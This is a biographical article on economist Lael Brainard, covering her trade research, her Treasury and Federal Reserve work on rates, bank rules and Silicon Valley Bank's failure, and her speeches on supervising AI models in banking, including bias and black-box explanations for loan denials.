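# Lael Brainard: her career at the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the National Economic Council, and her work on AI

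## Education, trade research and international posts, to 2013

Lael Brainard (born 1962) is an American economist who held senior economic posts under three Democratic presidents, Bill Clinton, Barack Obama and Joe Biden. She trained as a specialist in international trade and spent the first half of her career on trade, development and financial crises abroad. Her work on artificial intelligence came much later. *Lael Brainard*, a profile from Georgetown University, where she is now a fellow, lists AI with semiconductors and energy among the fields of investment policy she has worked in.

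Her main posts:

- around 1989–1990: staff economist, Council of Economic Advisers, under George H. W. Bush
- 1990–1996: assistant, then associate professor of applied economics, MIT Sloan School of Management
- mid-1990s to about 2000: Clinton White House, latterly as deputy national economic adviser
- 2001–2009: Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank
- April 2010–November 2013: Under Secretary of the Treasury for International Affairs
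- June 2014–February 2023: governor of the Federal Reserve, and its Vice Chair from May 2022
- February 2023–January 2025: director of the National Economic Council
- since then: fellowships at Georgetown and Harvard

The National Economic Council (NEC) is the White House office that coordinates economic policy across departments. Its director is the president's chief adviser on economic policy. The NEC runs no large programmes, so a director's influence depends on access to the president and getting departments to agree.

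The Treasury's international office deals with other countries' finance ministries. Senator Crapo (2026) said its under secretary covers global economic and financial developments, international financial regulation, and trade and investment. Senator Grassley (2019) said the job also includes work with the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble.

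The Federal Reserve is the US central bank. Its seven-member Board of Governors, in Washington, runs it and supervises banks. All the governors are also voting members of the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates.

### Why firms build plants abroad

Brainard, a diplomat's daughter, grew up in West Germany and communist Poland. She earned her first degree at Wesleyan University, in its interdisciplinary College of Social Studies, and a doctorate in economics at Harvard. Paul Krugman, later a Nobel laureate for his work on trade, sat on her dissertation committee, and Lawrence Summers, later Treasury Secretary, was a close mentor, according to the journalist Robert Kuttner (2020). Between her degrees and her university posts, she worked at the consultancy McKinsey. She told the Senate Finance Committee that she had advised American banks and one of the big three US carmakers,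 which was losing ground to Asian rivals (*Nominations of Dr. Lael Brainard, Mary John Miller, and Charles Collyns*, 2009). She also worked on microfinance in West Africa, according to the World Economic Forum's *Lael Brainard*.

Her best-known research, done at MIT, asks when a company will serve foreign customers by exporting and when it will build a plant in their country. Economists call the answer the proximity-concentration trade-off. Producing near the customer saves freight and tariffs. Concentrating production in one place saves the cost of a second plant. If *t* is the cost of getting one unit across the border, *q* the number of units sold abroad each year and *F* the yearly fixed cost of a second plant, the firm builds when

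*t* × *q* > *F*.

In an invented example, a firm sells 100,000 units a year abroad and pays $30 a unit in freight and tariffs, or $3 million in all. A plant abroad would cost $2 million a year, so the firm builds one and saves $1 million a year. If it sold only 50,000 units, freight and tariffs would come to $1.5 million and it would keep exporting. At that volume, it would build if a tariff increase pushed the cost above $40 a unit.

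The kind of fixed cost matters too. Each new plant needs its own machinery, so high plant-level costs favour concentrating production in fewer plants. But a company pays for a design or a brand only once and can then use it in any number of plants. Brainard formalised this in *A Simple Theory of Multinational Corporations and Trade*. In her model, firms from two countries can build plants in each other's markets until those plants entirely replace two-way trade in their products, even if neither country has cheaper labour or more capital than the other.

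This went against the dominant theory of the time, which explained multinationals by differences in the resources countries have in abundance. Under that theory, a firm puts the labour-intensive stage of production where labour is cheap, so investment should run mostly from rich countries to poor ones. Actual investment did not follow that pattern, and Brainard examined why in *An Empirical Assessment of the Proximity-Concentration Trade-off*, which the American Economic Review published in 1997. She noted that more than half of the direct investment that left the five largest industrial countries between 1961 and 1988 went to others in the same group, and that by 1988 the share was nearly 70%.

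To test her explanation, she compared two ways of selling abroad, exports and sales by foreign affiliates, across countries and industries. Her figures, from the late 1980s, covered US firms' sales abroad and foreign firms' sales in the United States. The main outcome was the affiliates' share of total foreign sales. As the theory predicts, this share was higher where transport costs and trade barriers were higher, and lower where plants had large economies of scale or governments put up barriers to investment.

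In an earlier version, *An Empirical Assessment of the Proximity-Concentration Tradeoff between Multinational Sales and Trade* (1993), Brainard estimated that 10% higher tariffs were associated with about 4.5% higher affiliate sales, and 10% higher freight costs with about 10% less trade. Some results did not fit the theory well. Freight costs had no reliable effect on the level of affiliate sales, and firms were more likely to have an affiliate in a nearby country than in a distant one, where an affiliate should save the most on transport.

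Summaries of the 1997 paper tend to omit that Brainard could not reject a much cruder model with only a fixed effect for each country and each industry. The apparent effects of tariffs and freight might therefore be due to other differences between countries.

Later research has mostly supported her findings. Helpman, Melitz and Yeaple used data on US multinationals to confirm that firms tend to replace exports with foreign production when transport is costly. Ramondo, Rappoport and Ruhl (2012) found that the median foreign affiliate of a US company ships nothing to its parent and sells mostly to unrelated customers in the country where it operates. Brainard had concluded in a companion paper, *An Empirical Assessment of the Factor Proportions Explanation of Multi-National Sales* (1993), that the cheap-labour theory accounted for only a small part of multinational activity into and out of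 the United States.

She also studied how offshore production affects jobs at home. With the economist David Riker, she estimated that hiring by a company's foreign affiliates displaced its American workers only modestly, and that workers in one low-wage country competed much harder with workers in another. These results help explain why she later worried less about outsourcing than her critics did. But they cover only production inside American multinationals, largely before China became a major exporter, so they could not be used to predict how imports from independent Chinese factories would affect American towns.

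### The Clinton White House and Brookings

Sources disagree about when Brainard joined the Clinton administration. Kuttner writes that she arrived in 1997 as deputy director of the NEC. But she told the Senate Finance Committee that she had worked in the White House during the Mexican financial crisis, which broke out in December 1994, and she coordinated White House staff work for the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting in Manila in 1996. In the record of her next confirmation hearing (Senate Banking Committee, 2014), she said she had spent more than six years in total at the NEC and the Council of Economic Advisers. She most likely became deputy director in 1997, and her MIT appointment probably overlapped with earlier government work.

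The Asian financial crisis began that July, when Thailand stopped defending its currency, and spread to Indonesia and South Korea. The Treasury and the IMF led the response. Brainard helped build a White House staff that could handle such problems, since until then neither the NEC nor the foreign-policy staff had been clearly responsible for international economics. The 21st Century China Center's speaker biography, *Lael Brainard*, credits her with involvement in the crisis's "successful resolution" but gives no details of what she did.

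She spent more of her time on China, and helped prepare for its entry to the World Trade Organization (WTO), the body that sets and polices trade rules. China joined in December 2001, after she had left. Her public argument for membership was partly political. In a speech that Kuttner quotes, she said it would advance market reform and the rule of law in China and give the country a greater "stake in peace and security".

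She was also the American sherpa for the 2000 G8 summit in Japan, responsible for preparing the president's positions. Leaders of some of the poorest countries attended for the first time, and the talks laid the groundwork for the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria.

Poverty abroad then became her main subject at Brookings, where she was a senior fellow from 2001 and ran the Global Economy and Development programme from 2006. She co-wrote a book on the Millennium Challenge Corporation, the aid agency that the Bush administration set up to reward well-governed poor countries. She also edited *Security by Other Means* (2006), which treated foreign aid as a way to strengthen American security and leadership as well as to provide relief. She held that offshoring services, like trade in goods, made the country richer overall but left some workers worse off. She and her colleague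 Robert Litan proposed wage insurance, which would temporarily pay workers who lost a job and took a lower-paid one part of the difference. Congress never adopted it on a large scale.

She also addressed enforcement in testimony to the Senate Finance Committee in 2008, urging the government to act first on the breaches of trade rules that cost the economy most. Senator Chuck Grassley, the committee's senior Republican, read that line back to her a year later.

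### The Treasury, 2009–2013

Obama nominated her as Under Secretary for International Affairs on 23 March 2009. The Senate took thirteen months to confirm her, during a world financial crisis, because of questions about her taxes. The Finance Committee checks the tax returns of every nominee it handles, and its staff found late payments of state and local taxes and discrepancies in what she had submitted.

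Senators disagreed about how serious this was. Kent Conrad, the Democrat who chaired her hearing, described "relatively minor tax problems" and said she had paid everything in full, with interest and penalties. Grassley complained mainly about her answers. In the Senate Finance Committee's *Grassley comment on Brainard nomination* (2009), he granted that the sums were not large compared with those of some other nominees that year. But he blamed the delay on the many rounds of questions it took to get complete replies, and criticised a "lack of candor, accuracy and timeliness". The committee approved her on 23 December 2009, and the full Senate confirmed her 78 to 19 on 20 April 2010.

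Some accounts, including a statement by Senator Brown (2022), date Brainard's Treasury service from 2009. She said she spent nearly five years at the department, which is correct only if she counted from the year of her nomination. She was under secretary for about three and a half years.

The euro crisis was one of two problems that dominated those years. From 2010 investors lost confidence in the debts of Greece, Ireland, Portugal and later Spain and Italy. European governments lent to the weakest members on condition that they cut their budgets. Some economists defended the cuts with the idea of "expansionary austerity", that smaller deficits would reassure businesses and households enough for the economy to grow. Brainard pressed her European counterparts to support demand instead, to spare people long unemployment and because the United States needed a strong partner. She told the Senate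 Banking Committee in 2014 that expansionary austerity "is a contradiction and does not work".

A fellow nominee at that hearing explained that countries whose economies had grown during budget cuts had usually been able to devalue their currencies, and their central banks had been able to respond. A euro member has no currency of its own to devalue, and a central bank whose interest rate is already near zero has little room to cut it further.

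Germany's government, the largest lender, did not accept Brainard's argument. It held that excessive borrowing had caused the trouble and that loans without budget cuts would encourage more of it. The euro countries did set up a permanent bailout fund, and in July 2012 Mario Draghi, president of the European Central Bank, promised to do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro. Borrowing costs in Spain and Italy then fell steeply. Budget policy changed much less, and in 2013 unemployment in the euro area was about 12%. Brainard's argument would predict this, but the result doesn't prove her right, because the countries that cut hardest were also in the deepest trouble to begin with. There is also no good way to tell how much American pressure, from Brainard or anyone else, influenced Draghi.

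The other problem was China's currency, the renminbi. Beijing bought dollars on a huge scale to hold it down, which made Chinese exports cheap. At her 2009 hearing, Brainard based her case on timing as much as fairness. She said a fixed renminbi had been stabilising at the height of the crisis, when neighbouring currencies were falling, but was now holding back the recovery and leading other Asian governments to intervene in their own currencies. American consumers could no longer drive global growth, she argued, so Asian economies would have to buy more themselves. She called the currency issue an "absolute top priority". When Grassley pressed her on whether it was one of the costly breaches she had told the government to target, she said that the choice of mechanisms was "more complicated" and that the Commerce Department had some of the jurisdiction.

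Premier Wen Jiabao publicly denied in March 2010 that the renminbi was undervalued, but China loosened the peg three months later. By the time Brainard left office in November 2013, the currency had gained about 12% against the dollar, less than critics wanted. Grassley had cited an estimate from the Peterson Institute, a Washington think tank, that it needed to rise by 21%, though the two figures don't measure quite the same thing. China also had its own reasons for letting the currency rise, including inflation at home. Two months after Brainard resigned, Obama nominated her to the Federal Reserve.

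### The dispute over her trade record

Her trade record became a public issue in 2020, when she was a leading candidate to be Biden's Treasury Secretary. The Nation Thailand (2020) reported that her Treasury years had earned her wide respect among foreign ministries and central banks, and that the Democratic left might press for someone less friendly to free trade. Common Dreams (2020) objected to her key role in trade deals that labour and environmental groups had widely criticised.

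Kuttner, a co-founder of The American Prospect, made the fullest case. He credited her with pushing Europe away from austerity but saw no sign that she had moved from the orthodoxy of the 1990s on trade. In his account, she worked on implementing NAFTA, the free-trade agreement with Canada and Mexico, and then on a WTO deal that required little of China beyond access for American investment banks. She supported bilateral deals without serious labour rights, voiced no concern about manufacturing jobs and valued outsourcing because it made consumer goods cheaper. At the Treasury, she resisted every attempt to declare China a currency manipulator. Kuttner reports that when Congress toughened the currency law in 2015, some progressive members joked that they should name it after her.

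The Revolving Door Project, a group that scrutinises government appointments, also cited the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a proposed trade pact among Pacific countries that Brainard had called a blueprint for future deals. It pointed to economic research on the "China shock", which found that the surge of Chinese imports destroyed jobs in exposed industries across the Midwest.

Several of these charges are overstated. NAFTA was already in force in 1994, and her main responsibility for it was a review of its first three years. China's terms of entry to the WTO included tariff cuts and the opening of service industries as well as access for banks. Some exporters mainly wanted to sell to China. Senator Maria Cantwell told Brainard in 2009 that Washington State, which sold China aircraft, software and farm goods, had roughly balanced trade with it. The charge that Brainard had no concern for workers'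 jobs is hard to reconcile with her proposal for wage insurance.

The critics have the weaker argument on the currency finding. The Bush administration had declined to name China a manipulator, and Obama's had declined twice before she took office. Charles Collyns, nominated alongside her, told the committee that the Treasury's reports had found the renminbi undervalued but had also found that China did not meet the test in the 1988 Trade Act. Kuttner says the policy came from above her. He complains that she was enthusiastic about it, and at her hearing she did commit herself to the goal without calling China a manipulator.

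The critics have a stronger case on China's entry to the WTO. She wrongly forecast that membership would bring the rule of law, and the Communist Party has tightened its control since. Many economists in both parties made the same mistake. But the job losses were concentrated in particular places, and the help that was meant to accompany open trade, including her own wage insurance proposal, mostly never came. She had spent years studying how trade moves production between countries, so she was better placed than most to insist on that help before the deal, but there is little sign that she did.

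## Interest rates and bank rules at the Federal Reserve, 2014–2023

The Senate confirmed Brainard as a Federal Reserve governor by 61 votes to 31 on 12 June 2014. ProPublica's *Senate Vote 136* records her confirmation as Vice Chair by 52 to 43 on 26 April 2022, with seven Republicans in favour. As a governor she chaired the Board's committees on financial stability, payments, and consumer and community affairs, and panels on the regional Reserve Banks and smaller lenders.

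Brainard never voted against the majority on interest rates in her almost nine years at the Federal Reserve, but she did so 22 times on bank rules between 2018 and 2020.

### When to raise interest rates

When Brainard arrived, the Federal Open Market Committee had held its main interest rate at 0–0.25% since December 2008. By autumn 2015 unemployment was down to about 5%, half its peak, and Janet Yellen, then the chair, expected to start raising the rate before the year ended. Higher rates take a year or more to slow the economy, so Yellen argued that if the committee waited for inflation to appear, it would have to raise rates abruptly and might cause a recession.

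Brainard argued for waiting to raise interest rates in a speech to business economists that October. Inflation was close to zero on the Federal Reserve's preferred measure, and about 1.3% without food and energy, against a target of 2%. Falling unemployment had done little to push inflation up. Demand was weak in China and other emerging economies, and the strong dollar made American exports harder to sell. She also argued that waiting too long would be easier to correct than moving too early, because the committee could raise rates as far as it needed to if inflation picked up, but had almost no room to cut them if the economy weakened.

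The committee raised the rate to 0.25–0.5% in December 2015, and Brainard voted for the increase. Officials then expected about four more increases in 2016. After a bad winter in world markets, they made only one, to 0.5–0.75% in December 2016. Brainard voted for that too, with three more planned for 2017, according to ABF Journal. By late 2019 unemployment was 3.5% and inflation was still mostly below 2%. Her reading of the economy held up well, though nobody can know what would have happened if the committee had waited longer to raise rates.

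Those years of low inflation led the committee to change its framework in August 2020. Policymakers worried that if inflation kept falling short of 2%, people would come to expect less than 2%. Interest rates would then settle lower, leaving the committee even less room to cut in a recession. In November 2019 Brainard had proposed what she called flexible inflation averaging. In her example, after five years of inflation between 1.5% and 2%, the committee would aim for 2–2.5% over the next five. The new framework adopted the idea without the numbers. After a long shortfall, the committee would aim for inflation "moderately above" 2% for some time. It also stopped treating low unemployment as a reason in itself to raise rates. Richard Clarida, then Vice Chair, led the review, but Brainard was among the most prominent advocates of the change. When the committee adopted the new framework, inflation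 was a little over 1% and the rate was back at 0–0.25%.

Consumer price inflation then rose from 1.4% in January 2021 to 7% in December. The committee kept its rate near zero all year and bought $120 billion of bonds a month until November. Brainard, like most of her colleagues, attributed the rise to reopening and shortages and advised patience. Lawrence Summers, her old mentor, had warned in February 2021 that the government's stimulus was large enough to set off inflation. The economists Gauti Eggertsson and Donald Kohn argued in 2023 that the framework had delayed the Fed's response, because the committee had promised to keep rates near zero until it had reached both full employment and 2% inflation.

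Brainard backed the Federal Reserve's fastest series of interest rate increases in four decades, which began in March 2022 with inflation at 8.5%. In April she said the Fed would soon start shrinking its bond holdings rapidly, and investors took this as a sign that even the committee members most cautious about raising rates had changed their minds. Inflation peaked at 9.1% in June. When she left in February 2023, the Fed's target rate was 4.5–4.75% and inflation had fallen to about 6%.

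She gave her account of the episode in a speech in November 2022. A central bank normally ignores a single supply shock, such as a jump in the oil price, because it passes before higher rates can have much effect. But the pandemic and then Russia's invasion of Ukraine had brought one shock after another. She argued that a long enough run of shocks can lead people to expect high inflation, and that the central bank must then act even if demand did not cause the inflation.

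Research by Ben Bernanke and Olivier Blanchard supports Brainard's view of what caused the inflation. They traced most of the 2021 surge to energy prices, food prices and shortages, and found that the tight labour market mattered more later. Inflation also fell to about 3% by mid-2023 without a rise in unemployment, which is easier to explain if supply was recovering. But shortages do not explain why the Federal Reserve was still stimulating demand in late 2021, when inflation was above 6%. In August 2025 the Federal Reserve dropped its policy of making up for past shortfalls in inflation.

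### The dissents on bank rules

After the 2008 crisis, Congress and the regulators made large banks hold more capital, meaning shareholders' money that can absorb losses, and more assets they could quickly sell for cash. In May 2018 Congress eased some of these rules. Randal Quarles, President Trump's Vice Chair for Supervision, led the Board's work on easing them, and Brainard regularly dissented.

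Brainard voted against the majority of the Federal Reserve Board twice in 2018, eight times in 2019 and twelve times in 2020, according to the Board's *Board Votes 2018* (2018), *Board Votes 2019* (2019) and *Board Votes 2020* (2020). The 2019 list has nine entries for her dissents, but two of them record the same decision on living wills, the plans banks file for their own orderly failure. *Board Votes 2017* (2017), *Board Votes 2021* (2021) and *Board Votes 2022* (2022) list no dissents by her. She also abstained five times, mostly on bank mergers.

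| Subject | Votes against |
|---|---|
| Capital, stress tests and payouts to shareholders | 8 |
| Fitting rules to the size and risk of large banks, domestic and foreign | 3 |
| Living wills | 3 |
| Volcker rule on trading | 3 |
| Collateral for swaps (a type of derivative) | 2 |
| Stable funding rule | 1 |
| Approvals of deals by Morgan Stanley and Toronto-Dominion | 2 |

The total overstates the number of separate disagreements, because she often voted against both the proposed and final versions of a rule. Not all of her votes were against loosening rules. In March 2019 she voted against leaving a capital buffer, which the Board can raise in good times, at zero.

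She lost every one of these votes, but her opposition had some effect. *How an Obama Fed appointee is scuttling Wall Street's bid*, a Reuters story from June 2019, reported that the threat of a dissent could change a rule or delay it for months, and that a final rule was easier to challenge in court if it had drawn a dissent. Jerome Powell, who had succeeded Yellen as chair, called differing views "very healthy".

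One of Brainard's dissents, in October 2019, was against changes to the Volcker rule, which stops banks with insured deposits from trading for their own profit. One test in the old version was whether a bank had bought something in order to resell it soon. Regulators found intent hard to judge, and banks complained that the test caught ordinary trading for customers. The new rule dropped the test for most firms. In her *Statement on Final Rule to Modify the Volcker Rule* (2019), Brainard objected that the agencies had never proposed removing it without a replacement. She also thought the new rule covered too little trading and relied too much on banks to police themselves. Events have not really tested her argument, because no large American bank has since failed because of speculative trading.

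Brainard's more important dissent, on 10 October 2019, was against Quarles's rule sorting large banks into four categories by size and other signs of risk, such as foreign business and reliance on short-term borrowing from markets. The 2018 law had raised the size at which the stricter rules applied automatically from $50 billion of assets to $250 billion, and left the Board to decide about banks between $100 billion and $250 billion.

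Much of the argument was about the liquidity coverage ratio:

liquidity coverage ratio = assets the bank can quickly turn into cash ÷ cash it would lose, net, in 30 days of stress.

Under the full rule this had to be at least 100%. The new rule cut the requirement to 85% for most banks between $250 billion and $700 billion. Banks between $100 billion and $250 billion no longer had to meet it unless they had at least $50 billion of short-term market funding, in which case the requirement was 70%.

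Quarles wanted rules to match each bank's actual risk. Congress had given him some authority for this. In a 2018 speech, quoted in testimony to the Senate Banking Committee (2023), he said that the new law "directs us to further tailor" the regulation of large banks. According to the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Open Board Meeting* (2019), he estimated that the changes would reduce capital by a few tenths of a percentage point and liquidity by about 2%, with no reduction for the biggest banks. Staff said the banks getting the most relief had simple balance sheets and stable deposits. These banks would still have to run their own liquidity stress tests and hold enough cash to pass them, which staff considered sufficient.

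Brainard replied, in her *Statement by Governor Lael Brainard* (2019), that the changes went further than the law required. At the meeting she got a staff member to confirm that the relief for banks above $250 billion came from work that predated the law. Her figures also looked less reassuring than Quarles's 2%, which was an average across all banks above $100 billion, including the largest, whose requirements hardly changed. She counted a $34 billion cut in required liquid assets for banks between $250 billion and $700 billion, and a $167 billion cut for those between $100 billion and $250 billion. She pointed out that two banks in the smaller group had run so short of cash in 2008 that they had to sell themselves to rivals. She argued that a bank's own stress test was no substitute for the ratio, because investors could not see or check it. Large banks were profitable and lending freely,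 so she saw little to gain from weakening their safeguards late in an economic expansion.

She had supported some relief, voting for the changes that the law required and for lighter rules for community banks. In her *Statement on Proposals to Modify Enhanced Prudential Standards for Large Banking Organizations* (2018), she said she had hoped to support a revision for simple banks with assets between $100 billion and $250 billion. The Board approved the new rules four to one.

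Some of her later dissents look over-cautious in hindsight. In June 2020 she opposed letting large banks keep paying dividends during the pandemic. The banks ended the year with higher capital ratios than they started with, though government aid to their borrowers helped a great deal.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, a California lender to technology companies with about $210 billion of assets, failed on 10 March 2023, three weeks after Brainard left the Board. It had taken in large deposits from start-ups, most of them above the insurance limit, and put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. On 8 March the bank announced a loss on bond sales and a plan to raise capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day and tried to withdraw another $100 billion the day after. Brainard, by then at the White House, worked on the government's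 response.

Michael Barr, Quarles's successor, led the Federal Reserve's own review. He blamed SVB's managers first, then supervisors who had been slow to see the bank's problems and even slower to make it fix them. SVB had 31 open supervisory warnings when it failed, three times the average for similar banks. Barr also found that the 2019 rules and a softer approach to supervision had made effective oversight harder (Federal Reserve, 2023). Powell, who had voted for those rules, endorsed Barr's recommendations.

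The review's figures support Brainard, with some complications. Federal Reserve staff calculated that under the earlier rules SVB would have had to meet the full liquidity ratio, and would have fallen short by about 9% (roughly $8 billion) in December 2022 and 17% (roughly $14 billion) in February 2023. SVB was also failing its own internal liquidity test, the safeguard that staff had called sufficient in 2019. This is strong evidence for her view that a private test cannot replace a public requirement.

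However, the full ratio would have applied only because SVB had more than $10 billion of foreign exposure, and the bank might have stayed under that limit to avoid it. Below the limit, SVB would have faced a reduced ratio, which Brainard was defending for most banks of its size. Staff found that SVB would have passed the 70% version.

An extra $14 billion would not have covered $42 billion of withdrawals in a day. The old capital rules would have made SVB count losses on some of its bonds, but not the larger losses on bonds it said it would hold to maturity. Its main capital ratio would have fallen from 12.1% to 10.4%, still well above the minimum. Annual stress tests would have started in 2020 instead of 2024, but the Congressional Research Service's *Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank, and P.L. 115-174* points out that the harshest scenario for 2022 assumed falling interest rates. Barr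 conceded that tougher rules "may not have prevented the firm's failure", as quoted in regreport.info's *Bank's board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023).

The strongest argument for the old rules is that they would have forced Silicon Valley Bank to publish its liquidity ratio every quarter and to deal with the shortage months earlier, while it still had time to raise money.

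Critics thought the review was too easy on the Federal Reserve. The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, argued in *A Mea Culpa from the Fed* that inflation and the Federal Reserve's own rate increases were to blame, rather than deregulation, as Barr had concluded. Brainard had voted for all of those increases. But other banks faced the same increases, and most had protected themselves better.

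Governor Michelle Bowman, who had voted for the 2019 rules, wanted outsiders to investigate Silicon Valley Bank's failure. She said in October 2023 that the Federal Reserve's internal reviews "have not reached entirely consistent conclusions", according to ABA Banking Journal's *Fed's Bowman seeks third-party review of bank failure response* (2023). As Vice Chair for Supervision, she later commissioned a new review and announced its first findings in September 2026. The review found that a "culture of risk aversion" among supervisors and unclear responsibility for decisions contributed to the failure, and that deregulation was not to blame, according to Law360's *Fed 'Risk Aversion' Contributed To SVB's Failure, Report Says*. Bowman said in *Regulatory risk aversion contributed to SVB failure* (2026) that supervisors "knew, or should have known" of the risks a year before the collapse.

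Senators had already objected to her hiring the consulting firm Starling Trust Sciences as reviewer. They wrote in a letter from the Senate Banking Committee (2026) that the firm appeared to have close ties to Quarles.

Both reviews found that supervisors failed to act on what they knew, and Brainard shares some responsibility for that. She sat on the Board's supervision committee, and in June 2021 she joined a unanimous vote to approve an application by SVB's parent company. The evidence supports her view of the rules over Quarles's. A bank in the group he considered low-risk failed for lack of cash, and its collapse raised fears about other banks, much as she had warned. It is much less certain that her rules would have saved the bank.

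### Instant payments and a digital dollar

Brainard had more success with payments. In August 2019 the Board voted to build FedNow, a public service that lets banks move customers' money within seconds at any hour. Only Quarles voted against it, arguing that a network owned by large banks already provided this service. Brainard answered that small banks should not have to depend on a single network run by their biggest competitors. FedNow opened in July 2023, and more than a thousand banks and credit unions joined within two years, though the private network still carried far more payments. She also promoted research on a digital dollar, electronic cash that the central bank would issue directly. In 2022 she told Congress that it could work alongside private digital currencies and give people a safe option if they stopped using cash. Opponents feared that the government would monitor spending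 and that people would move deposits out of banks, and Governor Christopher Waller called it a solution in search of a problem. The Federal Reserve never decided to issue one, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop work on the idea in January 2025. Brainard's payments work put her in charge of financial technology at the Board and led to her first speeches on AI.

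## How AI entered her work: bank supervision and lending, 2017–2021

Brainard gave two speeches in 2017 on fintech, the apps and online services that were starting to compete with banks or connect to them. In the April speech, *Where do banks fit in the Fintech stack?* (2017), she compared finance with smartphones, where companies easily build on each other's products. Outside developers wanted similar access to bank accounts. She thought "run fast and break things" was "ill suited" to a business in which one serious breach could damage confidence in payments, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Brainard* (2017).

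AI had a larger part in the November speech, *Where do consumers fit in the Fintech stack?* (2017). Brainard described apps that advise people on cards, savings and debt as "financial autopilots". Such an app might use records of how different kinds of people had fared with a credit card to predict how a new customer would fare. Its developer could use a ready-made model from a cloud company instead of training one.

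Brainard worried about whose interests the advice served. According to reports she cited, an app could earn $100 to $700 each time a customer took a card it recommended. Customers could not easily tell whether an app ranked a card first because it suited them or because the issuer had paid. She wanted firms to disclose the factors behind their recommendations. A year later, she raised the same issue about the models banks use to decide on loans.

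### Starting from existing rules

In November 2018, Brainard devoted a speech to AI, *What Are We Learning about Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services?* She focused on machine learning, in which an algorithm finds patterns in a large set of data without programmers writing the rules for each decision. Some banks already used machine learning to detect fraud and manage portfolios, and many hoped it would judge borrowers more accurately.

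She argued that regulators should first ask whether existing rules covered the risk and adapt them only where they fell short, and she proposed no new ones. She took this principle from a 2016 report by the Obama White House, and noted that the Treasury under President Trump had reached a similar conclusion about finance.

The most important of the existing rules was SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance on model risk management, or how a bank controls errors in its models. Examiners used the guidance, which is not law, to judge how well a bank ran its models. Under SR 11-7, qualified people who neither built a model nor use it should review it and be able to challenge it. If they cannot see how it works, for instance because the vendor keeps the design secret, the bank may still use it, but more cautiously or with compensating controls, such as a "circuit-breaker" that stops it when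 something goes wrong. Brainard applied the same reasoning to AI. A bank could use a model it did not fully understand if it had good enough controls on how staff used the results.

Brainard expected most banks to buy their AI from outside companies. The Federal Reserve's 2013 guidance on vendors already covered such purchases. It called for banks to investigate a vendor before signing a contract, monitor it afterwards and plan for the end of the contract.

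Brainard thought the scrutiny a model needed would depend on what was at stake. She predicted that criminals would use AI to send millions of phishing emails, each containing the victim's own bank details, and criminals have since begun using AI for phishing. Banks, she thought, might need equally powerful tools to stop them, even if those tools were hard to explain. Consumer lending needed more care, because lenders must avoid discrimination and tell applicants why they were rejected.

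Brainard also warned against driving innovation out of banks and into less regulated firms, a point she traced to her April 2017 speech. If examiners made AI too burdensome for banks, borrowers might still get AI-based loans from companies that bank examiners don't examine.

Her approach let banks go ahead without waiting for Congress or a new rule, and it suited fraud detection better than lending. Reviewers under SR 11-7 are supposed to consider the "design, theory, and logic" of a model, but Brainard acknowledged that even the creators of some AI models could not easily explain the models' results. A circuit-breaker can limit a bank's losses from such a model, but the bank still can't tell rejected applicants why they were turned down. In 2018 she hoped that research on explainable AI would solve this problem.

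### Bias that nobody intended

Both of her AI speeches used examples of bias from outside banking. In 2018 she described a tool for hiring software developers that Amazon had tried to build and then abandoned. The company had trained it on the résumés of past hires, who were overwhelmingly men. The tool learned to favor men and marked down graduates of two women's colleges.

Her 2021 example was a model that American health-care providers used to identify patients who would need extra care. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined it in *Science* in 2019. The model used patients' past medical spending to predict how much care they would need. But less money is spent on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the model rated Black patients as healthier than they were. The researchers estimated that correcting this would raise the share of Black patients among those selected for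 extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

In lending, lawyers call such harm disparate impact. It occurs when a rule that is neutral on its face hurts a protected group, whether or not anyone meant it to. A lender can leave race out of its model and still cause this harm, since a combination of other details, such as someone's school and browsing habits, may indicate race almost as well.

Brainard also thought AI might help the same groups. In *Supporting Responsible Use of AI and Equitable Outcomes in Financial Services* (2021), she cited an estimate that 26 million Americans had no credit record and another 19.4 million had too little recent credit history for a score. Black and Hispanic people were more likely to lack a score. A model that used other information, such as how reliably someone paid their rent, might show that many people without scores were good borrowers.

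### Black boxes and explanations

Brainard gave the 2021 speech on 12 January, at a Federal Reserve symposium for academics. Most of it was about black box models, whose inputs and outputs people can see but whose workings they cannot readily understand. She gave two reasons why machine-learning models tend to be black boxes. An algorithm builds the model, so no person has chosen how it solves the problem. The model may also rely on complicated interactions among many factors that people would probably never have found on their own. These interactions are also why such models can predict so well.

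She then argued that no single kind of explanation would suit everyone. A mathematical account might help the model's developers but be useless to a compliance officer, who oversees risks across the bank. A rejected borrower needs to know what to change. Managers who rely on a model to forecast the bank's cash needs want to know that it won't suddenly go wrong when conditions differ from its training data. She said some uses need little explanation, such as a "challenger" model that a bank runs alongside its usual one only to prompt questions from staff.

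Banks could get explanations in two ways. They could choose an interpretable model, which lets people see directly how it works, including how much weight it gives each factor. Or they could keep the black box and add a post hoc explanation, which a second program infers by varying the inputs and measuring how the outputs change. Brainard called this, in effect, a model of the model. She said that post hoc explanations may not always be accurate, because they are based on a model's behaviour rather than its underlying logic. Banks would have to decide when a post hoc explanation was acceptable and when they needed an interpretable model.

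The choice matters most for adverse action notices, which tell applicants why a lender turned them down or offered them worse terms. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 and the Fair Credit Reporting Act require these notices. Applicants can use the reasons to correct mistakes in their records, improve their chances next time or spot discrimination.

In an invented case, Dana applies for a loan. The lender's black-box model starts each applicant at 80 points, and the lender approves anyone who ends with at least 60. The model takes off 25 points if an applicant has high card balances, several recently opened accounts, or both. It takes off another 5 for less than a year in the current job. All three apply to Dana, so she scores 50 and the lender turns her down.

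Nobody at the lender can see these rules. To write the notice, the lender uses a simple post hoc tool that changes one detail of Dana's application at a time:

| Change to the application | Dana's score |
|---|---|
| None | 50 |
| Lower card balances | 50 |
| Fewer new accounts | 50 |
| Longer time in her job | 55 |
| Lower balances and fewer new accounts (not tried by the tool) | 75 |

Lowering Dana's balances makes no difference, because the new accounts still take 25 points off her score, and removing the new accounts makes no difference while her balances stay the same. The tool therefore picks out her short time in the job, and the lender gives that as the reason in the notice. Dana stays in the job for a year, changes nothing else and applies again. She scores 55, and the lender turns her down again. The first notice also broke the law, which requires a notice to give the reasons that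 actually counted in the decision.

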